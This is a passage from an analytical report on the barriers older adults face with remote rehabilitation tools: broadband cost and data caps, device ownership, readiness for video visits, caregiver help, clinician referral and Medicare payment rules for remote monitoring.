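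In April 2026, AARP, an American membership organisation for people aged 50 and over, asked 1,077 people in that age group about their internet bills. Of these, 64% said the cost caused at least some financial strain. Among those under strain, 49% had made a change because of it, such as switching plans or spending less on groceries. That is about three in ten of all respondents. AARP campaigns for cheaper broadband, and "at least some" strain may include people who merely find the bill annoying, so the share who made a change is better evidence of hardship.

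Most of these people were still connected, but a household struggling to pay may not stay connected for a whole course of rehabilitation. A 12-week exercise programme spans about three monthly bills. If a patient cancels her service in the second month, her therapist may see no recorded exercise for several weeks and conclude that she has stopped. The risk may be growing now that a federal subsidy for internet bills has ended. POTs and PANs reports that witnesses told Pennsylvania legislators the state could lose 233,000 broadband customers of all ages in 2027 because of affordability problems and a federal budget law.

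### Slow, capped and mobile-only connections

Some people who cannot afford both a mobile phone and home broadband keep only the phone. Pew Research Center found that 16% of Americans aged 65 and over had a smartphone but no home broadband in 2026, up from 3% in 2013. Among adults of all ages, the share was 29% in households with incomes under $30,000 and 7% in those with $100,000 or more.

A mobile plan offers far less data than a home connection. According to POTs and PANs' *The Myth of Cellphone-only Users* (2026), the average American mobile customer uses about 23 gigabytes a month over the mobile network, while the average home connection carries 767. Most plans, even "unlimited" ones, slow down or cut off at about 50 gigabytes. Most also limit tethering (connecting another device through the phone) to 20 gigabytes or less.

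Recovery tools fit within these limits more easily than the comparison suggests. A patient who already uses 23 gigabytes and adds twelve two-way video sessions reaches about 34, well below 50. Daily sessions would use 27 gigabytes, bringing her total to the 50-gigabyte limit. If she watched them on a tablet tethered to her phone, she would also exceed the tethering limit. On a cheap plan with 5 gigabytes, even twelve one-way sessions would be too many.

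If the company slowed her connection to 0.5 Mbps after she passed the limit, a 2 Mbps video call would become unusable, but a whole day of monitoring readings would take only 23 seconds to send.

Signal strength can matter more than the data allowance. POTs and PANs' *Closing the Senior Broadband Gap* explains that mobile broadband is fast only within about two miles of a mast, and many rural people live further away. Mobile companies also design their networks with relatively slow uploads, but a therapist in a video session depends on the patient's upload to see how she moves. The FCC counts almost 95% of homes and businesses as covered by 5G, but this figure assumes an upload speed of only 3 Mbps. That is enough for one 2 Mbps video, with little to spare if the signal weakens or someone else in the household goes online.

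The Copenhagen and Oxford monitoring systems described earlier used the mobile network, and patients' frequent contact with staff limited how long a lost signal could go unnoticed. An American hospital could do the same for the many older patients who have a mobile signal but no home broadband. It would not help patients who have no mobile signal.

### How many older Americans lack home internet

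Published estimates of the share of older people without home internet range from about a tenth to a third, depending on which people the researchers included and what they counted as a connection.

The highest figure comes from Older Adults Technology Services (OATS), a charity affiliated with AARP. Using the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, OATS from AARP (2025) reported that 32% of Americans aged 65 and over, or 19 million people, had no wireline broadband at home in 2023, down from 42%, or 22 million, in 2018. The 32% includes people who have only 5G home internet or a mobile plan. According to the trade news site Telecompetitor, the charity didn't count these services because they can be inconsistent, capped or subject to surprise slowdowns.

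The data scientist Hari Narayanan's lower estimate, published in Broadband Breakfast's *Researcher* (2026), is that 12.7 million people aged 65 and over have no broadband subscription. For each postal district, he multiplied the older population by the share of all households without a subscription. If 15% of households in a district have no subscription and 2,000 older people live there, his method counts 300 of them as unconnected. If the true rate among older residents is 25%, the correct number is 500. Narayanan thinks his total is too low because older people are more likely to lack a subscription than households overall, and because his data do not cover truly rural areas.

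However, America's Health Rankings, which also uses the American Community Survey, provides a more direct count. It found that in 2024, 88.2% of households with someone aged 65 or over had both a broadband subscription and a computer, smartphone or tablet. The other 11.8% lacked one or both. Narayanan's 12.7 million is about 21% of older people, based on the population of about 59 million implied by the OATS figures (19 million ÷ 0.32). The difference between counting households and counting people is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Narayanan may have used a narrower definition of broadband, in which case his total could be too high as a count of people with no internet at all.

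AARP's April 2026 survey seems to show the smallest gap, with 90% of respondents having high-speed internet at home. This is partly because AARP included people aged 50 to 64, who are more likely to be online. But age cannot explain all of it. If half of Americans over 50 are 65 or older, and only 68% of that half have a connection, the average could be at most 84%, even if everyone in the younger half had one.

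So the definition must matter too. Respondents with 5G home internet could reasonably say they had a high-speed connection, although OATS would not count it. Even so, Pew Research Center, which also counts wireless and satellite service, found home broadband among 83% of people aged 50 to 64 and 71% of those 65 and over, and no mix of those two groups can average 90%.

Some of the remaining difference may come from how the question was worded or who agreed to answer. AARP's survey firm weighted the results by gender, age, education, race and region, but not by income or internet access. If poorer or unconnected people were less likely to take part, the weighting would correct for this only partly. Chance would move a figure of 90% by only about two points in a simple random sample of that size. AARP uses both numbers. In an article about broadband grants, it says that more than 30% of people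 aged 65 and over lack high-speed service at home.

| Source | Year | Who | What counts as connected | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OATS from AARP | 2023 | People aged 65+ | Wireline broadband at home | 32% (19 million) |
| Narayanan, in Broadband Breakfast | Published 2026 | People aged 65+, mainly in metropolitan areas | A broadband subscription in the household | About 21% (12.7 million) |
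| Pew Research Center | 2026 | People aged 65+ | Home broadband, including wireless and satellite | 29% |
| America's Health Rankings | 2024 | Households with someone aged 65+ | Broadband subscription and a computer, smartphone or tablet | 11.8% |
| AARP | April 2026 | People aged 50+ | High-speed internet at home, as reported by respondents | 10% |

The Pew figures are the most useful for planning recovery care because they separate people who have only a smartphone from people who have no connection at all. Of the 59 million Americans aged 65 and over, 71% have home broadband and 16% (about 9 million) have a smartphone but no home broadband. The other 13% (almost 8 million) have neither, apart from a few who did not answer. Phone-only patients could use most monitoring and exercise tools if their plan and signal were good enough, but those with neither would need a landline call, a visit,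 or equipment with its own connection.

### Who goes without

The broadband gap is largest for older adults with low incomes. In 2023, only 48% of people aged 65 and over with incomes below $25,000 had wireline broadband, compared with 68% of all older adults, according to the OATS figures in Telecompetitor. The rate was 61% among people aged 75 and over. If that group makes up four in ten older adults, the rate among those aged 65 to 74 would be about 73%. Patients recovering from a hip fracture or a stroke are often 75 or over, so the overall figure will tend to understate how many of them lack broadband.

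Older adults who had not finished high school were also less likely to have wireline broadband (53%, against 68% of those who had). Low-income older people in the southern states had the lowest rates, according to OATS from AARP. The charity's director told a panel covered by Broadband Breakfast that broadband use is 12 to 15 percentage points higher among people aged 18 to 64 than among older adults, depending on the state.

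Pew Research Center reports home broadband rates by race and location only for adults of all ages. In 2026, 82% of White adults had home broadband, compared with 72% of Black adults and 70% of Hispanic adults. The rate for Asian adults was 81%, but Pew surveyed only those who spoke English. The rate was 84% in suburbs, 75% in cities and 72% in rural areas. Cities therefore trailed suburbs by 9 percentage points, nearly as much as the 12 points for rural areas. Cities rarely lack cables, so a policy that only builds networks would miss many city residents who have no connection.

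### Internet access and telehealth among people receiving home care

The best evidence on older people who are poor and ill comes from Urbanski, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Telehealth Use Among Older Adults Receiving Home- and Community-Based Services*. They analysed interviews from 2021 and 2022 with 3,680 people aged 65 and over in 15 American states. All lived at home and received publicly funded help, such as personal care or delivered meals. Only 58% said they had internet access, while the others had none or had it only some of the time.

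| Group | Share with internet access |
|---|---|
| Aged 65–74 | 66% |
| Aged 75–84 | 54% |
| Aged 85 and over | 46% |
| White | 61% |
| Black | 57% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 40% |
| Metropolitan area | 60% |
| Rural area | 54% |

The difference by place of residence could be due to chance, since only 219 participants lived in rural areas, but the differences by age and race were too large for that. The figures may make participants' home connections look better than they are, because interviewers counted internet service at a coffee shop or anywhere else the person spent time during the day. A patient is unlikely to use a recovery tool in a coffee shop if it involves doing knee exercises or discussing a wound.

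Of the participants with internet access, 49% had used telehealth at some point, compared with 27% of those without it. After adjusting for age, sex, race, place of residence, health and several other factors, Urbanski and colleagues estimated that participants with internet access had 2.51 times the odds of having used telehealth (95% interval 2.15 to 2.92). The ratio of the unadjusted percentages is smaller, since people with access were about 1.8 times as likely to have used it.

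This does not prove that internet access caused the difference. Urbanski and colleagues did not adjust for income, education, digital skill or device ownership. People with more education or family help, for example, may be more likely both to have the internet and to accept a video appointment. The interviewers asked about current internet access but about any past use of telehealth, so some people may have got a connection because a doctor offered them video appointments. The survey also did not record who had been offered telehealth.

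Hispanic participants had the lowest internet access of any group, yet 50% had used telehealth, a higher rate than among White participants. This suggests that internet access alone does not determine telehealth use. Relatives may have shared their connection or care workers may have brought a device, but the survey did not cover such help.

Even if internet access caused the whole difference in telehealth use between participants with and without it, giving everyone in the study access would raise use only from 40% to 49%, and about half would still never have tried telehealth. Among participants with the same access and similar health, the odds of having used telehealth were about a third lower for those aged 85 and over than for those aged 65 to 74.

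## Devices, skills and disability

Patients with a good internet connection still need a device that can run the tool and the ability to use it, often while ill or in pain. Most older Americans now own a smartphone, but a phone that works well for family calls may be too old or too small for an exercise app. Poor sight, shaky hands or the effects of surgery can also stop even confident users partway through a session.

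### Who owns which devices

In 2026, 79% of Americans aged 65 and over had a smartphone (Pew Research Center, *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026*). Most of the other 21%, about 12 million people, had a basic mobile phone, which can take a call from a voice assistant but cannot run an exercise app. OATS from AARP used 2023 census data to count desktop and laptop computers, and AARP asked people aged 50 and over about tablets and wearable devices in autumn 2025.

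| Device | Americans in the group | Year | Share who own one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | Aged 65+ | 2026 | 79% |
| Basic mobile phone only | Aged 65+ | 2026 | 14% |
| Desktop or laptop computer | Aged 65+ | 2023 | 73% |
| Desktop or laptop computer | Over 75 | 2023 | 67% |
| Tablet | Aged 50+ | 2025 | 58% |
| Wearable device | Aged 50+ | 2025 | 36% |
| Smartphone | All adults, household income under $30,000 | 2026 | 80% |
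| Smartphone | All adults, household income $100,000 or more | 2026 | 98% |

Computer ownership among people over 75 grew from 60% to 67% between 2018 and 2023. In AARP's surveys of people aged 50 and over, tablet ownership rose from 40% in 2016 to 58% in 2025, and ownership of wearables rose from 11% to 36%. People in their seventies are now more likely to own a tablet than people aged 50 to 69, which should help them use exercise apps that need a larger screen.

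The AARP figures are probably too high for the whole population, because the survey was online and excluded people who never go online. AARP put smartphone ownership at 90% among people aged 50 and over, while Pew found 91% for ages 50 to 64 and 79% for those 65 and over. Pew's figures would average 90% only if more than nine in ten people aged 50 and over were younger than 65, and the real share is much lower.

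An earlier survey by Pew Research Center (2017) found that among Americans aged 65 and over, 81% of those with household incomes of $75,000 or more owned a smartphone, compared with 27% of those with less than $30,000. The gap has probably narrowed as smartphones have spread. Pew's 2026 figures report age and income separately, with ownership at 79% for the older age group and 80% for the low-income group. Because age and low income are each associated with lower ownership, the rate among older people on low incomes is probably below both figures.

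One in ten older adults goes online only by smartphone, according to an analysis of 2023 census data by Digitunity (2025), a charity that promotes computer ownership. This group differs from the 16% of older Americans whom Pew found to have a smartphone but no home broadband, since some of those people may own a laptop.

### Why a smartphone may not be enough

A camera-based exercise app needs the patient to stand about 2.5 metres back, where she can see much less of what is on the screen:

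equivalent screen height at reading distance = screen height × reading distance ÷ viewing distance

To a user 2.5 metres away, a phone screen 15 centimetres tall looks as small as a 2.4-centimetre screen held 40 centimetres from the eyes, and a tablet screen 25 centimetres tall looks like a 4-centimetre one. Numbers displayed beside her knee would be hard to read on either, so she would have to rely on spoken cues or a helper. She would also need a stand, because a phone propped against a household object may leave her feet out of the picture.

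Old phones are another problem. Developers write apps for recent versions of a phone's operating system, and manufacturers stop updating older models, so a phone that still makes calls may be unable to install a new app. Many older people probably keep a phone for as long as it works. In an AARP survey, 52% of people aged 50 and over said they buy new technology to replace an old or broken device. People in this age group spent an average of $756 on technology in 2025. That would be more than 5% of the average resident's income at 2Life Communities, the housing charity near Boston, which is $14,000.

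Recovery tools can also fail when people share a phone. If a husband takes the couple's only smartphone to the shops, his wife's chest sensor has nothing to send its readings to. An app that estimates walking speed from the phone's motion sensors would record his steps instead of hers.

Many of the residents at 2Life own only a smartphone, the charity's technology director told a panel covered by Broadband Breakfast. She said websites, especially medical portals, often fit badly on a small screen, and poor eyesight makes them even harder to use. A patient may therefore be able to open a message from her surgeon but not find the reply button.

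### How many older patients are ready for a video visit

Falvey and colleagues (2024) estimated how many older rehabilitation patients in the United States were ready for treatment by video. Readiness, as measured by survey, meant having the device, the experience and the physical or cognitive ability for a video visit. The researchers used 2015 and 2020 data from the National Health and Aging Trends Study, a nationally representative survey, on 5,274 people aged 70 and over who had received rehabilitation at home or in the community.

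Researchers classed people as unready if they had no internet-enabled device, had limited skill in using one, or had a severe cognitive, visual or hearing impairment. About two in three people were ready.

Readiness was much lower in some groups, but the odds ratios need converting before they say much about numbers of patients. Suppose that 70% of people who were not financially strained were ready. An odds ratio of 0.37 for financially strained people then gives:

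odds in the comparison group = 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33

odds in the strained group = 2.33 × 0.37 = 0.86

share of the strained group who were ready = 0.86 ÷ (1 + 0.86) = 46%

The same steps give the other figures in the last column.

| Group | Comparison group | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Share ready if 70% of the comparison group were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural residents | Other residents | 0.75 (0.60 to 0.94) | 64% |
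| Financially strained people | People not under financial strain | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.53) | 46% |
| Black adults | White adults | 0.23 (0.18 to 0.30) | 35% |
| Hispanic adults | White adults | 0.17 (0.11 to 0.27) | 28% |

The 70% readiness figure for the comparison group is an assumption. If it were 80%, the figure for financially strained people would be 60% instead of 46%, and there would still be a gap of 20 percentage points. Living in a rural area made far less difference to readiness than money or race, so a service that helped only remote areas would miss most of the inequality.

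The low figure for Hispanic adults contrasts with their relatively high use of telehealth in the home-care survey by Urbanski and colleagues. The two studies covered different people, and a measure of patients' own devices and skills would not count any help from relatives.

Readiness today may differ from these estimates. Far more older people own a smartphone than in 2015, so fewer will now be unready for lack of a device. But the definition leaves out home broadband, so a person could count as ready without any connection at home. It also leaves out weak or shaky hands, pain, and impairments that are not severe. And a video visit is easier than camera-based exercise, because the patient can sit close to the screen and the therapist can talk her through any trouble.

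Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many clinics replaced appointments with video calls, Lam and colleagues (2020) estimated that 38% of older Americans were not ready for a video visit. That is close to the one in three that Falvey and colleagues found, but the people in the two studies differed in age and use of rehabilitation, so the small difference between the estimates is not evidence of progress.

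*Access, Readiness and Willingness to Engage in Allied Health Telerehabilitation Services* reports a survey of 260 adults receiving care such as physiotherapy from a large health service in Sydney. While 72% had access to the technology, only 38% met the researchers' criteria for readiness, and 53% were willing to try telerehabilitation. Older patients were less likely to be ready, with an odds ratio of 0.95, presumably for each year of age. If so, the odds of being ready at 80 would be about a third of those at 60 (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Unlike the American researchers, the Sydney team found no difference between patients from minority cultural or language backgrounds and other patients.

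In AARP's surveys, 30% of people aged 50 and over also said they lacked the digital skills to take full advantage of being online. But the share who had used generative AI, which composes text or pictures, rose from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. It was 42% among those with a job and 21% among those without. Most patients in their late seventies are retired, so the lower figure is the better guide to them, though it may overstate their use because it comes from an online survey.

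### What happened when a clinic offered video visits

A Miami clinic for frail veterans recorded how many of its patients could complete a video visit between March and October 2020, when it stopped seeing patients in person (Lamba, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Differences in Challenges to Using Telehealth*). The patients were over 65, with an average age of about 73, and had complex illnesses that put them at high risk of going into hospital or a nursing home. Staff tried to telephone all 110 patients and reached 72, of whom 65 agreed to a remote appointment.

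| Stage | Patients remaining | Patients lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a remote appointment | 65 | |
| Had a suitable device and an internet connection | 36 | 29 |
| Chose video over the telephone | 25 | 11 |
| Completed the visit by video | 19 | 6 |

The last six patients had trouble with the connection, camera, microphone or installation despite a good deal of help. A coordinator had telephoned each of them the day before, helped to install the app and held a practice visit to test the camera and microphone. Help was also available during the appointment. These patients had their consultations by telephone instead, which would not have been possible with a tool that relied on video of their movements.

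Veterans who completed a video visit were in better health than those who had a telephone visit. Problems with walking, stepping or balance affected 53% of the video group and 84% of the telephone group. On a 30-point test of memory and thinking, 42% of the video group had a normal score, compared with 11% of the telephone group. The patients with the worst balance may gain the most from rehabilitation at home, but they were the least likely to manage the technology.

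However, 11 of the 19 patients who completed a video visit scored below the normal range. The clinic's earlier records were also a poor guide to who could complete a visit. Only nine of the 19 had reported a high-speed connection or data plan at their first assessment, six to twelve months before. Staff asked again when they telephoned, but a service that relied on the old records might have turned away the other ten.

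The study was small, most veterans are men, and all the patients attended one city clinic. It also took place early in the pandemic, before many older people had tried video calls. A clinic repeating it today would probably find that more patients had a device.

### Unused devices in rural China

In the Miami clinic, lack of equipment excluded more people than anything else. In *The usage divide of digital health technology in age-friendly home modifications*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied homes that already had the equipment. A public programme in Bishan, a district of Chongqing in south-west China, had adapted older people's homes and fitted digital health devices such as blood pressure monitors, wristbands, electronic pillboxes and fall sensors. The researchers visited 24 households in June, September and December 2024, watched people use the devices in 186 sessions, and interviewed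 residents, relatives, health workers and technicians.

A 79-year-old man took 42 minutes to complete the six-step setup of an electronic pillbox. On his first attempt, he did not hold a button down for the required three seconds. On his second, he switched the box on but accidentally erased the settings, and on his third, he pressed the wrong combination of buttons. He finished only when a relative guided him by video call. He said his old pillbox had simply opened, and he wondered whether he was now "too old and useless".

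Other failures were more dangerous. A 68-year-old woman with acute stomach pain tried to reach a doctor through a video terminal, but she pressed the information button instead of the similar-looking consultation button and did not get help in time. A 70-year-old man saw a message on his wristband that the network was not connected. He restarted it, then put it aside, hoping the fault would clear. It stayed disconnected for two weeks, until a health worker happened to visit, and a hospital relying on it would have received no readings in that time.

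People sometimes had to relearn a device after an update. One man had mastered the three steps for calling a doctor by video when an update added an identity check and a symptom form. Fall sensors also gave false alarms when people bent down. Community staff phoned in response, and several families switched the sensors off.

Installers typically gave two to three hours of training to cover three to five devices, and used many technical terms such as "cloud synchronization". A community worker admitted that the sessions were mostly about completing an assigned task and taking photographs for the record. In remote villages, residents waited five to seven days for a technician. Community workers thought families should help, while relatives thought the government and the manufacturers should.

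Some residents refused the technology for reasons that a simpler screen would not have addressed. An 86-year-old man refused to let a wristband track him in his own home and asked whether he was a child or a criminal. Another man kept his health records off an online system because he feared that someone would exploit them.

According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues, most residents had largely stopped using the devices after about a month. Every household had had its equipment for at least three months before joining the study, so the researchers could not have observed the first month, and the figure is rough. They also chose the households for variety, so the proportions may not apply to the whole district. The residents' accounts are better evidence of how people stop using the devices than of how often this happens. The accounts may also understate the effect of disability, because the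 study excluded people with severe cognitive impairment and people with sight or hearing loss that aids could not correct.

### How poor health interrupts each step

**Sight.** A patient with poor sight may be able to take a measurement but not read the result. An 83-year-old woman in the Chongqing study had mild cataracts and a glucose monitor that displayed black 12-point characters on light grey. She held it close to her eyes and tilted it, but still had to ask her daughter-in-law for the number. With a camera-based app, she might not notice that her feet were out of the picture or that the app was showing a warning.

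Hearing loss interferes with some of the tools that are otherwise easiest to use. A cataract patient who mishears a voice assistant's question about flashing lights may give an answer that hides a serious problem. Someone exercising across the room from a phone may miss its spoken corrections. There is little research on how to adapt rehabilitation for patients with hearing loss. The 2025 review *Ethics and Equity Challenges in Telerehabilitation for Older Adults* lists hearing problems, vision problems, balance disorders and the risk of falls as possible gaps in the evidence.

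**Dexterity.** Weak or trembling hands make it hard to press the right button, fasten a cuff or change a battery. The pillbox in Chongqing had buttons about 6 millimetres across, set close together, and residents with a tremor kept hitting the wrong one. Older people prefer buttons of about 20 millimetres, according to research that Zhang, Liang and colleagues cite. Patients with steady hands can also struggle after a shoulder operation if they have to strap on a sensor with one arm in a sling.

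**Memory.** Someone with poor memory may manage each step but lose track of the order, forget the password or leave the sensor uncharged. The Miami results suggest that mild impairment need not exclude people. *A Scoping Review for Usage of Telerehabilitation among Older Adults* (2022) also considers remote rehabilitation possible for older people with mild cognitive impairment, but calls for larger studies that include people of low socioeconomic status.

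A woman who used an exercise app easily before her knee replacement may find it much harder in the first days at home, when she is in pain. Attaching a sensor below the knee means bending a swollen joint. If she drops the phone, she may be unable to pick it up, and strong painkillers can make her too drowsy to follow instructions. A readiness check before the operation would miss these difficulties. Unlike the other problems in this section, they usually ease, but they are worst when she most needs someone to notice a complication.

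Many older patients have more than one of these problems, and an alternative that solves one may require an ability that another has impaired. For example, speech can replace small print for a patient with cataracts, but not if she is also hard of hearing.

### What a caregiver can make up for

A relative or paid caregiver can read the screen, hold the tablet, strap on the sensor and remember when the next reading is due. Many older people expect to need such help. In Pew Research Center's 2017 survey, 48% of Americans aged 65 and over said the statement that they usually need help with a new device described them very well.

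In the Miami clinic, 53% of the veterans who completed a video visit had a caregiver, compared with 30% of those who had a telephone visit. Staff also reached 16 patients who had no visit, and none of them had a caregiver. This fits the idea that caregivers help patients use the technology, but Lamba and colleagues did not record whether caregivers helped during the appointments. Patients with a caregiver may also have been easier to schedule or more willing to keep an appointment.

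Doing a task for someone does not teach them to do it. One son in Chongqing set up his mother's pillbox in three minutes, but when she tried to do it alone, she could not remember the first step. That kind of help is enough for equipment that needs setting up once, but not for daily exercise sessions or an app that looks different after an update.

Distance and lack of time limit how much families can help. In 19 of the 24 Chongqing households, the adult children worked away all year and came home for fewer than 30 days on average. When they taught their parents, a session lasted about ten minutes. Some parents avoided asking for help. A 77-year-old woman said her children were under pressure at work and she did not want to trouble them with something so small.

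American families may have different habits, but a daughter who works full-time in any country will struggle to fix a sensor that comes loose at midday. A husband who is at home may be as old as the patient and have poor sight himself. If the tool includes questions about bowel movements or low mood, the patient may not want a relative to enter the answers. A health service that assumes there is a helper at home therefore needs to ask who the helper is, what they can do and when they can do it.

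### Is usability a bigger problem than access?

Ine (2026) argues in *The Digital Divide in Geriatric Care* that poor design, not lack of access, is the main reason older people do not use digital health tools. In Ine's account, most programmes supply a connection, a device or lessons but leave the product unchanged. Older users run into small type, jargon and confusing menus. They make mistakes, lose trust in the tool and give up. Other people conclude that older people are unable or unwilling to learn, although studies find that they readily adopt technology that suits them.

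The Chongqing study supports much of this, since the residents had the devices but small buttons, faint displays and long sequences of steps kept many from using them. Skill seemed to matter more than equipment in a 2021 survey in Franklin County, Ohio, where more than 70% of older respondents named literacy and education as the biggest hurdle, according to the county official quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Better design would remove only part of the need for these skills.

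Ine's evidence is too weak to show that usability matters more than access to a device or connection. The paper reviews earlier literature and does not compare how many people a better design would bring in with how many a free device or connection would. Many of the studies it draws on test interfaces, and researchers normally give each participant in such tests a working device, so the tests can identify confusing menus but not how often people are excluded because they have no device.

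The paper also partly supports the case for access. It says that older adults embrace technologies that are "inexpensive, intuitive, and socially supported", and only "intuitive" is about design. Elsewhere it lists cost, along with usability, as a limit on what older people spend on technology. For a patient living on $14,000 a year, the price may rule out a device before she ever tries to use it.

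In Miami, 46 of the 65 veterans who agreed to a remote appointment did not complete it by video. Lack of a device or connection accounts for 29 of them, or 63%. Difficulty with the technology could account for at most the other 37%, and some of those veterans may simply have preferred the telephone. In Sydney, ability seems to have mattered slightly more than access. There, 28% of patients lacked the technology and another 34% had it but were not ready, assuming that everyone who met the readiness criteria also had access.

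The size of each barrier therefore depends on who the patients are. In a programme that has already equipped every home, a missing device cannot explain any remaining failures. Lack of access is likely to exclude more people among frail or poor patients who have to use their own equipment.

AARP asked people aged 50 and over what would hold them back from buying new technology. A quarter named data privacy, 20% doubted its value or interest to them, 18% named cost, and the same share named set-up and support. Only 14% named design and ease of use, although about 60% of respondents in the same research did not think today's technology was designed with them in mind. People can find a product badly designed and still buy it. The question was about buying technology, though, and a patient who receives an app from her hospital may have different worries.

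Older people who start using home health technology often keep using it. *Tele-Rehabilitation and Tele-Diagnostics in Shoulder Disorders*, a review, contrasts the findings of Falvey and colleagues with a study in which older members of a digital programme for muscle and joint pain took part more consistently than younger ones. *Identifying the Added Value and Requirements of Telerehabilitation in Home-based Geriatric Rehabilitation* cites a systematic review that found strong adherence among older patients, despite widespread concern about usability. This may be because remote care spares them tiring journeys, or because people who would have struggled never enrolled. In either case, older patients do not necessarily abandon imperfectly designed tools.

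Access and usability also affect each other. A woman may have no tablet because she cannot afford one, or because she tried her sister's and could not work it. A survey would record both as lack of a device. Cheap phones tend to have smaller or dimmer screens, so having little money can also lead to usability problems.

A trial could separate the effect of a tool's design from the effect of access to equipment. Researchers would recruit patients who lacked a suitable device or connection and randomly assign them to the standard version of the tool or a simplified one. Within each group, half would receive a device with mobile data and half would have to find their own. Comparing how many patients in each of the four groups were still using the tool after 12 weeks would show the effect of each change and any extra gain from combining them.

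## Access to healthcare: referral, payment and follow-up

Most clinical recovery tools reach patients only through a health service, unlike general-purpose chatbots, which anyone with a phone can open. A clinician has to prescribe the exercises in an app such as Rehabi, and a hospital has to specify which cataract patients the voice assistant Dora calls. Even older adults with fast broadband, a tablet and experience with video calls will go without a tool if nobody offers it to them or if their clinic has no staff to review the results.

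### Leaving hospital

Before patients go home, hospital staff plan the care they will need there, such as visits from a nurse or a referral to physiotherapy. This is a good time to introduce a recovery tool, because staff can teach patients in person, as they do on the wards in Singapore's ATLAS programme. If patients leave before anyone mentions the tool, someone has to reach them at home. The Miami veterans' clinic lost 38 patients because it could not reach them by telephone, and 29 because they lacked a suitable device or connection.

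Unequal referral can also limit who gets a tool. Suppose a hospital refers 80 of every 100 well-insured patients to a rehabilitation service, but only 60 of every 100 poorly insured ones. If the service gives an exercise app to half of the patients it sees from each group, 40 of every 100 well-insured patients get the app, compared with 30 of every 100 poorly insured patients. The service would miss this gap if it checked only its own records, because those leave out the patients who were never referred. It would have to count from the hospital's discharge list instead.

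### Which patients clinicians choose

Once a patient reaches a rehabilitation service, a clinician usually decides whether to offer remote care. *Telerehabilitation in Community Stroke Services* (Chandler, Dorer and colleagues, 2026) examines how staff in the East of England make that decision. Between April 2023 and March 2024, the researchers held discussion groups with 20 people and then ran an online survey. Most of the results come from 49 clinicians who had used telerehabilitation, mainly by video or telephone. They worked in community teams or in early supported discharge teams, which help people leave hospital sooner and continue their rehabilitation at home.

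Only 10 of the 49 routinely offered telerehabilitation to every patient. Another 18 offered it selectively, to people they thought might like it.

The researchers asked staff to rank ten factors that affect whether a patient is suitable. A factor earned ten points each time someone ranked it first, nine for second place, and so on down to one point for last:

score = sum over all respondents of (11 − rank)

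Access to equipment scored highest, followed by the patient's preference. Age, location and the presence of a caregiver scored lowest. These averages can hide disagreement, because a factor that half the staff ranked first and half ranked last would average 5.5 points, the same as one that everyone ranked in the middle.

Checking whether a patient has a device before booking a video session is reasonable, but it excludes patients who can't afford one unless the service can lend them one. A speech and language therapist in the discussion groups said many of her patients had no device, or only a basic mobile phone that they rarely used.

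Age may influence staff more than its low score suggests. One physiotherapist said her team had assumed older patients would not manage, but was "quite surprised how well that worked". A speech and language therapist admitted that staff probably used "a bit of bias" in deciding whom to ask about video. A rehabilitation assistant pointed out that some people of 35 or 40 have no Wi-Fi, while a 98-year-old may have an iMac. These are individual remarks, and Chandler and colleagues did not record which patients received an offer. The ranking shows what clinicians believe they take into account, which may differ from what they do.

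The low score for caregivers is also surprising, because the Miami veterans who managed to use video were more likely to have a caregiver. If British staff give little thought to caregivers, they may rule out some patients who could manage with a relative's help.

Of the 49 clinicians who had used telerehabilitation, 42 said they could identify who would benefit most from it. But in the wider group of 67, which included clinicians who had never used it, only about a third were satisfied with their training in how to assess suitability.

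They may also underestimate how willing patients are. Only 20 of the 49 believed that patients enjoyed telerehabilitation. Of the ten stroke survivors and one caregiver who answered the survey, nine said they would be comfortable using it, and ten would accept it if it meant being seen sooner or more often. All 11 wanted a say in the decision, but only four rated the quality of remote care as equal to that of face-to-face therapy. Only two had experience of telerehabilitation, and people who fill in an online survey are probably more comfortable with technology than most.

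Patients need to be selected for telerehabilitation. The clinicians regarded cognitive problems, loss of sight or hearing, and severe difficulty communicating as warning signs. One occupational therapist worried that a video call does not show details such as how much space there is around the toilet. Fewer than half of the 49 clinicians thought telerehabilitation was as safe as seeing the patient in person.

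A service can still ask every patient. Asking takes a few minutes, and a clinician can still recommend visits to someone for whom remote exercise would be unsafe. *Ethics and Equity Challenges in Telerehabilitation for Older Adults* supports offering the technology widely. It cites research in which people on lower incomes were about as satisfied with digital health services as richer people once they had access, and other work in which clinicians' support made older people more likely to adopt the technology. A clinician who assumes that a poorer patient won't be interested may therefore cause the low uptake she expects.

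### What Medicare covers

In the United States, a clinician who wants to offer a tool must also consider who will pay for it. Most Americans aged 65 and over have Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), divides remote monitoring into two types (*Telehealth & Remote Monitoring*, 2025).

Medicare pays for remote physiological monitoring, which covers body measurements such as blood pressure, weight and blood oxygen, only if the device collects the readings electronically and uploads them automatically. The paper diary that patients kept in the Oxford service would not qualify, so Medicare will not pay for this monitoring if a patient can only write down her blood pressure.

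Remote therapeutic monitoring covers other information about a treatment, including how the muscles and joints are working and whether the patient is following the programme. Patients can report some of this information themselves. This type of monitoring is the closer match for exercise coaching.

Medicare will not pay for both types of monitoring at once, and only one practitioner can bill for monitoring a patient in any 30-day period. This is awkward for older people with several illnesses. If a woman with heart failure already sends her weight and blood pressure to a cardiologist who bills for monitoring them, her physiotherapist cannot also bill for monitoring her exercises that month. One of them has to monitor her unpaid or do without the data.

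Medicare also restricts payment for remote monitoring after surgery. It often pays a surgeon a single fee, known as a global surgery payment, for an operation and the related care before and after it. In these cases, CMS allows separate payment for remote monitoring if it addresses an underlying condition unrelated to the operation. After a knee replacement, a practice could bill for monitoring the patient's heart failure, but her surgical team would get no extra fee for monitoring her knee.

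The surgeon's fee already covers post-operative visits, but patients may not be getting them. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) refers to several years of data showing that these visits are not taking place. A surgeon who is paid the same with or without the visits has little financial reason to add an app that creates more results to check, but a hospital that wants to avoid readmissions might pay for one.

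The patient usually has to pay a share as well. Under Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services, she normally owes 20% of the approved fee once she has met a yearly deductible, unless other insurance covers it. If monitoring fees came to $100 a month, she would owe $20 a month, or $60 over a three-month programme. The practice needs her consent before it starts monitoring, and a patient who is already struggling to pay her internet bill may refuse.

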